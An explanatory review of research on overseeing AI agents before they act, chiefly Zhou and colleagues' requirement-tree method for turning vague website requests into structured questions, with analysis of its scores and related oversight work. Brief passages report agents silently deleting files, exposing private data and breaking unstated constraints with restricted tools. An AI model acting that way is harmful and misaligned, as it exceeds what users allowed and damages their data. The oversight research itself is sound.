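# Overseeing AI agents by asking users small, structured questions before the agent acts

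## What does it mean to oversee an agent before it acts?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions through tools such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), a browser or an email account. Overseeing an agent before it acts means deciding what it should do and what it is allowed to do while there is still nothing to undo. Deciding this early matters because people tend to give agents large jobs in very few words.

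Suppose the owner of a lighting shop asks an agent, in one sentence, for an official website for smart lighting products. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., 2026) illustrates its method with this request. An agent can start at once, but it will have to decide many things the owner never mentioned. The site might be a catalogue or a shop that takes orders. If it takes orders, someone has to choose the payment methods and the countries it ships to. Some visitors will already own a smart-home hub and want to know which bulbs work with it, while others will need to learn what a hub is. The request also doesn't specify whether the agent may register a domain on the shop's credit card or put the site online before anyone has looked at it. The owner probably has firm views on a few of these points, doesn't care about several, and has never thought about the rest.

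A chatbot that misreads a request gives a poor answer and the user can try again, but an agent goes on to act on its mistake. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for help planning a wedding. From that one request, the agent might research venues, compare prices and draw up budgets. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that an agent working with less human oversight has more room to misread what its user wants. The damage can be hard to reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mentions agents that silently delete files or make private data public.

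### What a request can leave open

User intent means what the user wants from a task, including wishes they have not stated or could not state without help. A request is underspecified when it leaves open something the outcome depends on. For example, a request for a website can leave out the typeface if the owner would accept any, but it is underspecified if it doesn't say whether the site should take orders.

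*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the intended task into a goal (the final state and the deliverables), a context (the inputs and surroundings the agent must work with) and constraints (which actions the user permits, what needs approval and what must stay untouched). Any of these can be missing or ambiguous, with several reasonable readings. For the lighting shop, "a website" is an ambiguous goal, the location of the current product list is missing context, and a ban on opening the customer database is a constraint the owner may never think to mention.

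To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues wrote a complete version of 48 computer tasks and six degraded versions of each. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls). A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and kept to every intended constraint. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 12.5% when the goal was missing, and 19.4% when the context was missing. When constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but no run succeeded because every finished run broke a constraint the agent hadn't been told about.

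That zero is partly a result of the experiment's design. An agent can hardly obey a rule it never received, and the test environments contained restricted tools that it could use. The score for missing goals is also low partly because the agent sometimes sensibly stopped to ask a question, and the experiment supplied no replies. In the lighting shop, the two kinds of failure would still look different to the owner. A missing goal leaves the work unfinished, so the owner is likely to notice that something has gone wrong. When a constraint is missing, the owner may well get a finished website, with no similar sign of a problem.

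It would help if agents reliably asked for clarification, but in three of the four harnesses they did so in only about a tenth of the underspecified runs, and in the fourth in about a quarter. Huang and colleagues estimated how success rates would change if every agent that asked had then performed as it did with complete instructions. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Agents seldom ask about a restriction when they have no sign that one exists, so someone else has to raise it.

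Real users leave gaps of this kind too. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. In 176 of the 203 conversations where a researcher rephrased the question after seeing an answer, the final wording included information missing from the first. Often this was the question's scope, such as a period or a population. In other cases it was the correct technical term or a preference about the answer.

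The three people had already come back to rephrase their requests, so they cannot show how common the problem is. They do show that people sometimes realize what they left out of a request only after they see an answer. If the answer is a research report, they lose some time waiting, but an agent may have already spent money or published pages by the time they find out what they wanted.

### Why the user cannot simply say more, or check more

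Zhou and colleagues identify two gaps between a user and a capable agent. The specification gap is that users cannot fully say what they want, because they lack either the knowledge to see which constraints matter or the time and attention to write everything down. The verification gap is that the agent's output is often too long and complicated for the user to check.

Both appear in the lighting example. An ordinary assistant first asks for the owner's initial ideas, a question too open to answer well. It then asks about compatibility with brands such as Philips Hue and LIFX, which is too technical for many owners. Finally, it announces a finished website of more than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The owner is poorly equipped both to instruct the assistant at the start and to inspect the website at the end.

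Zhou and colleagues describe the weakness as partly situational, not just a result of inexperience, and interviews with professionals support them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports mid-2025 interviews with 17 developers who regularly used software agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers could write the code themselves, but they still struggled to judge how much detail an agent needed, and one compared composing a coherent prompt to writing a story. Checking the agent's work was also hard, because they understood code less well when they had not written it. Each time the agent fixed one fault, they felt obliged to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

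The two gaps also make each other worse. An owner who never decided whether the site should take orders has nothing to check the finished site against. Wen and colleagues gave agents research questions both in full and with details removed. When details were missing, the agents tended to fill them in with assumptions from their training instead of asking, and their answers met significantly less of the original need. Yet in the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as well as they did with the full questions, so a reader who checked the citations would have found little wrong.

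### Supervising a system more capable than oneself

Researchers treat overseeing an agent before it acts as a case of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they could not do or check unaided. These methods are hard to test because judging whether the supervision succeeded requires someone who can check the work.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. A non-expert supervises the model using the method being tested, without help from specialists. A specialist then judges the result, so the experimenter learns how close the non-expert came to supervising the model well.

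*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chat assistant. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about long stories that participants had too little time to read. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at its best, and people who could question the model scored 75%. Results on the story questions followed a similar pattern. The trial was simplified, with an answer key in place of experts and very few participants. Participants also sometimes accepted false claims that the model stated confidently.

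Zhou and colleagues adapt the sandwich to the website problem. Their non-expert has an intent but can offer only a short opening request. The model turns what it learns from the user into a requirements document, a description of what the product must do that an agent can build from. An expert then compares that document with the original intent. The researchers chose to judge a document because reviewing a whole codebase takes expertise, and because a programming bug is easy to confuse with a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. In most of their runs, language models play both the user and the expert. The work later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*.

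The larger difference is timing, since most earlier proposals for scalable oversight help people judge something a model has already produced. In critique, a second model points out flaws in an output. In debate, models argue for and against a proposed answer in front of a human judge. Other methods split a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to assess. Zhou and colleagues object that these methods come late in long tasks, because an agent that misread the request at the start may have already done a lot of work based on that mistake. They want oversight to start with the instruction.

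Overseeing an agent before it acts is newer in the research literature than in practice. Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does, all of which apply to a system already at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also did much of their oversight before the agent acted. They configured what it could touch, drafted plans with it and cut large tasks into small ones, partly to have less to review later. Zhou and colleagues add a procedure for people who would not know how to do this on their own.

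### Where a person can step in

A user has several opportunities to exercise control over an agent, and each puts something different in front of them. For the lighting website they look like this:

- Answering questions first: the owner sees a structured choice, meaning a question with a short list of answers to select or rank, and picks, say, a catalogue over an online shop before any work starts.
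- Setting standing rules: the owner sees whole kinds of action and decides that the agent may edit site files freely, must ask before it spends money and may never open the customer database.
- Reviewing a plan: the owner reads a description of the intended pages and steps, changes what looks wrong and accepts the rest.
- Approving each action, or direct approval: the owner sees one proposed step, such as a command that installs a payment module, and allows or denies it.
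- Inspecting the result: the owner sees the finished website and decides whether to keep it, ask for repairs or start again.

People can also watch an agent while it works, though the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined setting constraints in advance, watching the agent and reviewing its work afterwards. They adjusted the amount of oversight to the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had.

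These opportunities are poor substitutes for one another. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that users who approve only a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command, while users who see every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Longer tasks make the second problem worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states in its tenth principle that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer chains of work, and that people should instead decide at defined points, based on the action's risk and reversibility. Long before approving each action becomes impossible, users can develop approval fatigue, which means they pay less attention after answering many prompts.

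Standing rules spare the user most approval prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares designs including one in which the participant wrote four rules in advance, and these determined whether an action ran, stopped or came back for approval. Overreach here means an action that goes beyond the task the user assigned. Rules can restrain it if they are specific enough. Zhu and Cai's example of a vague instruction is "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable.

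But a rule about permission says little about purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* also distinguishes between what an agent is technically allowed to do and what the user intended. An agent could obey every rule the shop owner set and still build only a catalogue when the owner wanted to sell lamps online. Conversely, the owner might carefully answer twenty questions about the design, and the agent might still email every past customer to announce the launch because none of the questions was about email.

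Of the five, the opening questions are the easiest place to correct a misunderstanding about purpose, since no work depends on the answer yet. Zhou and colleagues arrange them in a requirement tree, which breaks the task into topics and subtopics, with a few structured choices to settle each one. They acknowledge that an early misunderstanding can spread through the whole document, because each answer shapes the questions after it. The agent may then follow the document faithfully and build the wrong website, and the owner would still have to catch the mistake in the plan or the finished site.

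## How is a vague request broken into choices a user can answer quickly?

Zhou and colleagues work through their requirement tree in short interviews, each about one small topic, and a language model revises the tree after each interview.

### The procedure step by step

The algorithm starts with the user's short request and an empty record of preferences.

1. Build the tree. The model drafts a plan for interviewing the user, with five fixed main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), user experience and business rules. It fills in the subtopics from what it knows of the industry, since the request itself usually mentions very few.
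2. Choose a topic. The system works through the unresolved topics depth first, meaning that it follows one branch to its end before it starts another. It asks questions only at the ends of branches, where the topics are most specific.
3. Ask the user. Most questions are structured choices, and with each answer the user gives a confidence between 0 and 1. "Don't care" and "don't know" are valid answers too. After "don't care" the model skips the point or tries another angle, and after "don't know" it explains the question in plainer terms.
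4. Summarise the answers. The model condenses them into a node preference, a short specification of that one topic, and adds it to the record.
5. Revise the rest of the tree. With the whole record in view, the model may add, remove or rewrite topics that are still open. It must leave completed topics as they are.
6. Write the document. Once steps 2 to 5 have dealt with every topic, a model combines all the summaries into one requirements document.

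Zhou and colleagues instruct the model not to ask about points that are already clear or where it can identify the best choice, so the user doesn't see every decision. This saves the user time, but it leaves the model to decide which points need the user's input.

### One request, three topics

One worked example in the appendix is a Spanish-language news website for readers in Peru and the rest of Latin America. The first branch of its tree, the product overview, has three subtopics: product positioning, market analysis and business model.

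The model starts with product positioning. It asks the user to picture the ideal reader and offers three profiles: professionals who follow current affairs, younger people who care about public issues, and general readers who are tired of clickbait. The user ranks professionals first, general readers second and younger people third, with a confidence of 0.8. The model builds on this answer by asking how the site should gain an advantage over its competitors and appeal to professionals. It offers data-driven journalism, investigative journalism, expert analysis or comparisons between countries, and the user picks data-driven journalism with a confidence of 0.9.

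The model then writes its summary, in which professionals are now the primary audience, general readers are the secondary one, and data-driven journalism is the core focus. The summary no longer mentions younger people, but it adds a slogan and a note about building a team of journalists and data analysts, neither of which comes up in the two questions printed in the appendix.

The model deletes the market analysis topic when it revises the tree, so the user never has to answer a question about the size of the market, people's reading habits or the competition. A note in the appendix attributes the deletion to the user's preference.

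The business model remains in the tree and comes next. Its open points are advertising, subscriptions, content licensing and other revenue. The printed example ends here, but the system would also use the earlier answers to write questions on this topic. One might be whether professional readers should pay for their own subscriptions or the site should sell access to their employers. The system would then move from the product overview to the core functions.

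By this point, two quick answers have set the audience and the editorial focus, and they probably shape every later question. This is how the method saves effort, but it also means a poor early answer can do a lot of damage.

### Dividing the intent instead of the work

Zhou and colleagues make three claims for the design:

- Users find it easier to compare options than to write requirements.
- Answers about small topics, carried forward from one topic to the next, add up to guidance for the whole product, so the user never has to keep all of it in mind.
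- The tree can have any depth, so the same procedure should suit larger tasks for as long as the user can cope with the questions.

The idea of building strong guidance out of small judgments comes from amplification, an older proposal for scalable oversight. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the results into a final answer. The model then learns to produce such answers directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round of harder questions.

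The paper's example is a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. A person comparing them might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and each question splits further. The experiments were much simpler. They used five computational puzzles, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person, so they did not test whether people can break up real tasks.

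In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested decomposition with human labellers. A fixed procedure cut novels into passages. A model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. Labellers could judge each summary without reading the book, because they only needed the text it was based on. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment. The finished summaries included important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context.

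Amplification and book summarisation both divide the work, whereas the requirement tree divides the user's intent. This reverses the roles, so the model asks the questions and the person answers. It also makes mistakes harder to find. A labeller can trace a doubtful sentence in a book summary back to the original passage, but a preference at a node of the tree can be checked only against what the user had in mind, and the user may not have thought about the matter before being asked.

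In the requirement tree, a model both splits the task and puts the pieces together, so the person also loses the job of combining the answers. Christiano and colleagues considered it essential that a person do this, because it takes value judgments, such as how much risk to accept in return for a lower cost. With the tree, the user can say that privacy matters and that convenience matters, each under its own topic, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

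### Is choosing easier than specifying?

Zhou and colleagues cite an online essay about scalable oversight for the claim that comparing is easier than specifying. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested a similar claim with 267 people. Each participant chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of the model received the choices and another received the instructions, and both had to predict what the person would pick in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy with the instructions. With as few as two choices, the model predicted as accurately as it did with the written instructions.

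The three-point gap averages over large differences between people. About half communicated better through choices, a quarter communicated better through writing, and the remaining quarter did equally well with both. Participants were also poor judges of which method worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, they did no better than chance at choosing the more accurate one.

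A question about a lottery can give the prizes and the odds, which are all people need to know, but a question about software has to describe behaviour the user hasn't seen. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called Socrates. It starts with a list of candidate programs that all fit what the user has asked for so far, and uses multiple-choice questions to find the one the user meant. For example, if a table has several rows for the same person, should the program return one row per person, one per person and date, or one per original record? Users answered these questions 38% more accurately than they labelled examples of correct output. This is good evidence for multiple choice over labelling, but the study did not compare multiple choice with writing a specification.

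Some questions are hard to answer in any format. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent, which asked them about ten features such as the neckline and the material. They could answer directly, or ask for examples or an explanation first. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

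The requirement tree handles only part of this. When a user answers "don't know", the model explains the question again in simpler words, which helps if a technical term confused them. It helps less if the user needs to see two page layouts side by side to choose between them. Commercial tools have begun to address this. Anthropic offers developers a tool that lets its Claude agents ask users multiple-choice questions, and an optional setting shows a visual mock-up next to each answer.

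### Do separate answers add up to one coherent product?

Suppose a product depends on twelve yes-or-no choices. Together they allow 2¹² = 4,096 specifications, and the user can pick any one of them with twelve answers. Questions with four options could do the same in six answers, since 4⁶ is also 4,096. Either way, the user gets a precise result without reading through all the alternatives.

Some of the 4,096 specifications contradict themselves because two answers can conflict. Twelve answers form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations. If one combination in one pair is unworkable, a quarter of all the specifications (1,024) contain a contradiction. If six pairs with no answers in common each have one unworkable combination, only 3⁶ = 729 sound specifications remain. Users don't answer at random and will avoid the obvious contradictions, so they are more likely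 to run into those that only someone with technical knowledge would notice.

Suppose a user asks for a recipe-sharing site, another of the requests that Zhou and colleagues use. The user chooses no user accounts under "signing in", so that visitors can start reading at once. They then choose to save favourites across devices under "saving recipes", so that a recipe found on a phone also appears on a laptop. Each choice is sensible on its own, but they conflict because the site can only show the same favourites on both devices if it has some way to tell that the devices belong to the same person, which is the main purpose of an account.

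There are several ways out, and each costs something:

- The site could have accounts after all, which overrides the first answer.
- It could email visitors a sign-in link. Nobody needs a password, but the site has to store email addresses.
- It could give each visitor a private code to copy from the phone to the laptop. The site then stores no personal details, but anyone who loses the code loses their favourites.
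- It could keep favourites on a single device, which overrides the second answer.

The best choice depends on why the user didn't want accounts. If it was because passwords annoy people, the emailed link works well. If the user didn't want to hold personal data, the code is better, because the link requires email addresses. The menu recorded the user's choice but not the reason, so someone has to ask again.

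The procedure doesn't reliably lead to that question. When the model reaches the topic of saved recipes, the record already contains "no accounts", and a careful model could point out the clash, but Zhou and colleagues instruct it to discuss only the current topic. When it revises the tree, it must keep the plan logically sound but can't change a completed topic. If the clash gets through, the model that writes the document has to break one of its instructions, which are to avoid conflicts, omit nothing and introduce no new features. Keeping both answers unchanged leaves a conflict, dropping one omits a feature, and a private code would be a new feature. The algorithm has no step for going back to the user.

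Checking all 66 pairs would not be enough either. Suppose the user also rules out codes and emailed links because they look untrustworthy. Any two of the three answers are compatible, but all three together are impossible. A site without accounts can synchronise favourites through a code, a site without codes can synchronise them through accounts, and a site with neither can keep them on one device. Twelve choices contain 220 groups of three that could conflict in this way.

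Socrates builds its questions so that the user's answers can't contradict each other. Every option stands for a group of complete candidate programs, and each answer removes the programs that don't fit. The next question covers only the remaining programs, so at least one working program is left whatever the user picks. This requires a finite list of candidates whose behaviour the tool can analyse formally. Nobody has such a list for a whole website, and the requirement tree contains topics rather than finished designs.

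Zhou and colleagues claim that the tree can grow with the task, depending on how much the user can handle, and they tell the model to keep a revised tree about as complex as the original. A larger tree can represent a larger task, but the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of choices. Going from 12 choices to 24 doubles the user's work but raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 66 to 276. Extra depth also adds work. Five branches with three topics each have 15 end points, and splitting every topic into three makes 45. Users may answer later topics less carefully, and somebody still has to make sure that the answers fit together.

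### What revising the tree can repair

Revising the remaining questions is useful when an answer changes what is worth asking. The model can drop a topic that no longer matters, as it did with market analysis, add one that has become important, or phrase later questions to suit what the user has already chosen. Revision does much less to fix an answer that was incomplete or mistaken when the user gave it.

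An answer can be incomplete because the right option was missing. Zhou and colleagues judge the result against a target document that represents the hidden intent. The appendix prints one for a Spanish-language news site modelled on the Peruvian newspaper *La República*, and it lists professional fact-checking as a core competitive advantage. When the model in the worked example asked how the site should gain an advantage, its four options did not include fact-checking. The user chose data-driven journalism, which is also in the target document, so the answer was correct but left out something important. The tree mentions fact-checking tools under a later topic, content review, so a later question might have captured it.

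Barnaby and colleagues require every question to have options that don't overlap and that together cover every remaining candidate. A model writing options for a news site can aim for this but can't verify it, because it has no complete list of what people want from news sites. Anthropic warns developers that the options Claude offers won't always cover what users want, and advises them to add an "Other" choice that accepts free text. LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, which defines a similar tool for agents, makes "Other" available on every multiple-choice question.

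An "Other" option works well for users who know what is missing from the list. In one of Zhou and colleagues' sessions with a real person, about a university website, the model offered five goals and an "Other" option. The person chose three goals and added nothing. They may have been satisfied with the list, but users can't type in a feature they have never thought of, and those are the users the method is meant to help.

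A more systematic interview can reduce the number of missing topics. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) presents OntoAgent, an interviewing agent that follows a structured set of question areas drawn from the practice of experienced requirements analysts. It first selects what to ask about and then words the question to fit the conversation. A checklist like this helps the agent avoid missing a whole subject, but the model still has to think of the answers to offer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority lies in forming the set of options. The paper is about systems that shape people's access to opportunities, where much more is at stake, but its point also applies when a model writes a menu and the user can only choose from it.

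### The "recommended" label

In another real-user session, the product was a tool that monitors how fast a website loads. After a first set of questions proved too complicated, the model offered a simpler set with one option per question marked "recommended", and told the person to reply "use recommended" if unsure. The person accepted the recommendations on alert sensitivity and on what should count as "slow", but rejected the third, on which regions to cover, and asked for global coverage.

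The answer about slowness differs from the others because its recommended option was "not sure". By choosing it, the user let the system select the measurements, which is reasonable if they don't mind how the tool measures speed. But the summary template has no field for the user's confidence or for whether an option was labelled, so a reader of the final document can't tell whether the user had a firm preference.

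A "recommended" label resembles a default, which *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes as an option that takes effect unless the person actively chooses another. Defaults are powerful because keeping them takes no thought. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites US retirement plans, where enrolling new employees automatically raised participation from 49% to 86%. A "recommended" label is weaker because the user still has to reply, but it is also advice from a system that seems to know the subject. The instruction to choose the recommended option when unsure brings the label closer to a true default.

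Language models follow defaults even more closely, which matters because models simulate the user in most tests of the requirement tree. In *Nudging Decision Models* (2026), three AI models that make choices for users chose between two products. They picked the target product 47% to 49% of the time without a default, and 97.5% to 99.9% of the time when it was the default. These models had little preference between the products, while a simulated user in the requirement tree has a hidden document to consult, so the effect there may be much smaller. Still, a simulated user may accept recommendations more readily than a person would, or for different reasons. None of these experiments measured the effect directly by comparing people's answers to the same clarifying question with and without a "recommended" label.

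Software developers already see such labels in Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for writing a specification before an agent writes code. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, Spec Kit's clarification command asks one question at a time and shows a recommended or suggested answer, which the user accepts or replaces. An add-on listed in GitHub's *Community Presets* puts a recommended option on every question and gives the reasoning behind it, which the user can then disagree with. Spec Kit also copies each question and answer into the specification, so a later reader can at least see what the user was responding to.

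### When an early answer is wrong

In the news website example, an early misunderstanding could spread in the way Zhou and colleagues warn of. Suppose the user ranked professionals first because that profile sounded the most respectable, but the site needs a mass readership. The next question asks what would appeal to professionals, so all its options build on the mistake. The summary then turns the ranking into a primary audience, and market analysis, the topic most likely to make the user reconsider the audience, drops out of the tree. When the questions reach the business model, the user may say that the site has to depend on advertising. That should cast doubt on the choice of audience, but product positioning is complete and the model is not allowed to rewrite it. The model could add a new topic that reopens the question, but it has no instruction to look for such doubts.

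An error therefore does more harm the earlier it occurs. The confidence scores give some protection, because a low score prompts the model to explain more, but it also prompts the model to guide the user more strongly. So the model steers users most when they have no settled view, and these users are the least likely to object if it has misunderstood them.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that users were less likely to catch a mistake in an AI assistant's recommendation after answering questions about the topic. In the experiment, 180 people asked an assistant for help with everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions with two options each, and the assistant followed their answers. Two of the three recommendations that each participant saw broke a requirement that was on the screen throughout. In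 one case, the assistant suggested a smart lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive after the installation deadline.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than those who had answered none. They also spent less time reviewing each recommendation (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). They accepted 60% of the recommendations with a fault in a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with a fault elsewhere.

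Part of the extra acceptance was justified, since the recommendations did fit these people's preferences better, and they also accepted more of the faultless ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation. It also asked only two questions about a smart lock, whereas people might become more careful or more tired during a long interview about a website. But in both the smart lock and the recipe site, the system follows a preference and breaks something else that depends on it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system run its own extra checks on the topics it has asked about, where users are most likely to let a mistake through.

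## Do small choices bring the result closer to what the user wanted?

User satisfaction is weak evidence that a requirement tree works, because answering questions can make people feel understood even when the result is wrong. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter test by deciding in advance what the user wants, hiding it from the model that asks the questions, and measuring how much of it appears in the requirements document.

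### How the experiment works

The test covers 37 real websites. For each one, the researchers collected its interface components, used a language model with web search to find public descriptions of the site, and had a model turn this material into a requirements document. This document serves as the user's hidden intent. They then generated a short request like one a non-expert might type.

A request can leave out much of what the user wants. One request asks for a site where people without technical skills can preview attractive website templates and use them straight away. The intent behind it is a directory of more than 300 templates for WordPress, a popular system for running websites, with filters by industry and a split between free and premium templates. A model that sees only the request might guess some of the filters, but little in the request suggests WordPress.

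Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, simulates the user. Its instructions contain the whole hidden intent and describe an entrepreneur who can't code and understands technology at about a high-school level. The model must answer "don't care" to anything the intent doesn't cover and "don't know" to anything too technical. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and a Claude model in this role, but neither gave those two answers.

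Three models write the documents: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each works in three ways:

- Without dialogue: the model receives only the short request and works inside its maker's coding tool (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI), which accepts every step automatically.
- With free-form dialogue: the model questions the simulated user over several turns, with no tree and no advice on how to ask.
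- With the requirement tree: the model asks structured choices, topic by topic.

Gemini often broke the format that the tree requires, so o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, revised the tree in its place.

### Scoring one document

A language model splits each hidden intent into separate requirements, and another model, Qwen3-235B, judges which of them the finished document satisfies. The alignment score is the share that it satisfies. For a document D and requirements r₁ to rₘ:

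alignment score(D) = (1/m) × Σ I[D satisfies rᵢ]

Here I equals 1 if the document satisfies the requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

The appendix shows part of the scoring for the site-speed monitor, where the user accepted the recommended option on two of three questions. Nine requirements concern the user's experience of the tool. The document earned a full point for each of four: a web interface for daily monitoring, dashboards that update in real time, analysis of past trends, and immediate test results. It earned half a point for each of three: views by hour, minute and second, filters by place and network, and integration that doesn't slow the monitored site. It earned nothing for an API (a way for other programs to fetch the data) or a command-line tool. The score is therefore (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 9, or 0.61.

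The judge's instructions allow half a point for requirements that a document mentions but describes too thinly, although the formula has no half points. This document would score 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44, if half points counted as failures, and 0.78 if they counted as successes. The judge presumably followed the same instructions for the main results, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that a document fully satisfied 67% of the requirements.

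The two "recommended" answers didn't directly cause the API and command-line tool to be missing, since none of the printed questions were about how people would access the data. A non-expert is unlikely to mention either feature unprompted.

Details can also be lost when the user chooses the right option. In the session about a university website, the user put efficient delivery of information first, an option that listed campus news as an example. The finished document still scored zero on the requirement for a news centre.

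Omissions lower the alignment score, but additions don't. In one of the printed examples, the user picks Alipay from a list of three payment methods, and the final document offers five, including payment on delivery in some areas. Zhou and colleagues present this as balancing the user's preference with expertise. A shop owner might welcome the extra methods or object to paying for four unrequested integrations, but the score would be the same. Since a clear mention is enough for a full point, a method that produces longer documents has an advantage.

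### The results, and the 54%

The overall scores and the tree's relative gains were:

| Document writer | No dialogue | Free-form dialogue | Requirement tree | Gain over free-form | Gain over no dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% | 19% |

The tree had the highest overall score with all three models, but its lead varied widely. On a list of 50 requirements, it would satisfy about nine more than Codex with GPT-5, but only one more than Claude Code with Claude. Zhou and colleagues report no margins of error, and with only 37 websites, the small difference with Claude could easily be due to chance.

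The 54% improvement in alignment reported in the abstract is the relative gain over free-form dialogue for Gemini alone, the largest of the three gains. Much of it comes from a weak baseline, since Gemini scored lower with free-form dialogue (0.359) than when it never spoke to the user (0.464). Claude also did slightly worse with free-form dialogue than without any. Someone who already uses one of these coding tools would care more about the last column, where the gains range from 4% to 39%.

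Even the 54% gain depends on averages that are hard to reproduce from the scores Zhou and colleagues give for the five parts of the document. For Gemini with free-form dialogue, these scores are 0.618, 0.448, 0.369, 0.336 and 0.242, which average 0.403 rather than the reported 0.359. With the tree, they average 0.528 rather than the reported 0.554, so the gain on plain averages is 31%. The same calculation gives a gain of 18% for GPT-5 rather than the reported 33%, and 11% for Claude rather than 9%.

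No single set of weights reproduces the overall scores from the scores for each part. Parts with more requirements should count for more, so a plain average needn't match the overall score, but the weights should be roughly the same in every row because every method faced the same lists of requirements. With GPT-5 and free-form dialogue, the first two parts (product overview and core functions) scored at least 0.671 and the others at least 0.444, so an overall score of 0.503 is possible only if the first two carry at most 26% of the weight. With Gemini and the tree, the first two parts scored at most 0.594 and the others at most 0.523, so an overall score of 0.554 requires the first two to carry at least 44%.

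The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as averaging website by website, but Zhou and colleagues don't give one. The abstract of the ICML version, *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, repeats the 54%. The tree still scores higher on the plain averages, so the discrepancy affects the size of the improvement more than its direction.

### Where the extra points come from

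Zhou and colleagues emphasise the gains in core functions, where GPT-5 with the tree beat Codex by 0.237. But compared with free-form dialogue, GPT-5 gained least in core functions (0.077) and most in non-functional requirements such as speed and security (0.128). Gemini gained most in user experience, where its score rose from 0.242 to 0.447. The tree scored lower in two categories: Claude Code did slightly better on user experience, and both of Gemini's alternatives did better on the product overview.

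This pattern would make sense if free-form conversations are mostly about what the product is for and end before they reach security or page layout. The tree procedure has to deal with every branch, so it can't end early.

Other research also finds that models are poor at interviewing users without guidance. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had seven models interview a simulated user about 101 websites and measured the share of details missing from the opening request that each model uncovered. The best model uncovered 32%. Models did moderately well on how a site should behave and what it should contain, but they uncovered almost nothing about visual style. Their useful questions also tended to come late, so an interview that stops early misses a lot. The 32% isn't comparable with the alignment scores, which also give credit for requirements that a model guessed correctly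 without asking.

To see which components mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed some and rescored the first two parts of the document, with GPT-5 asking the questions. Structured choices without the tree improved the score for core functions by 4.7% over free-form dialogue. Adding the tree, with o4-mini revising it, raised the gain to 11.7%. If these are relative gains, the version with o4-mini did as well as the full system, which improved the same score by 11.4% in the main results. A small model seems good enough to revise the tree.

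The test doesn't separate the effects of the tree's different features. Adding a tree gives the model a checklist, confines it to one topic at a time, carries earlier answers forward and rewrites later topics. Zhou and colleagues don't test a tree that stays fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether the revisions help or whether a good checklist would do just as well. They also don't report how many questions each method asked in the main comparison, so the tree might do better partly because it asks more.

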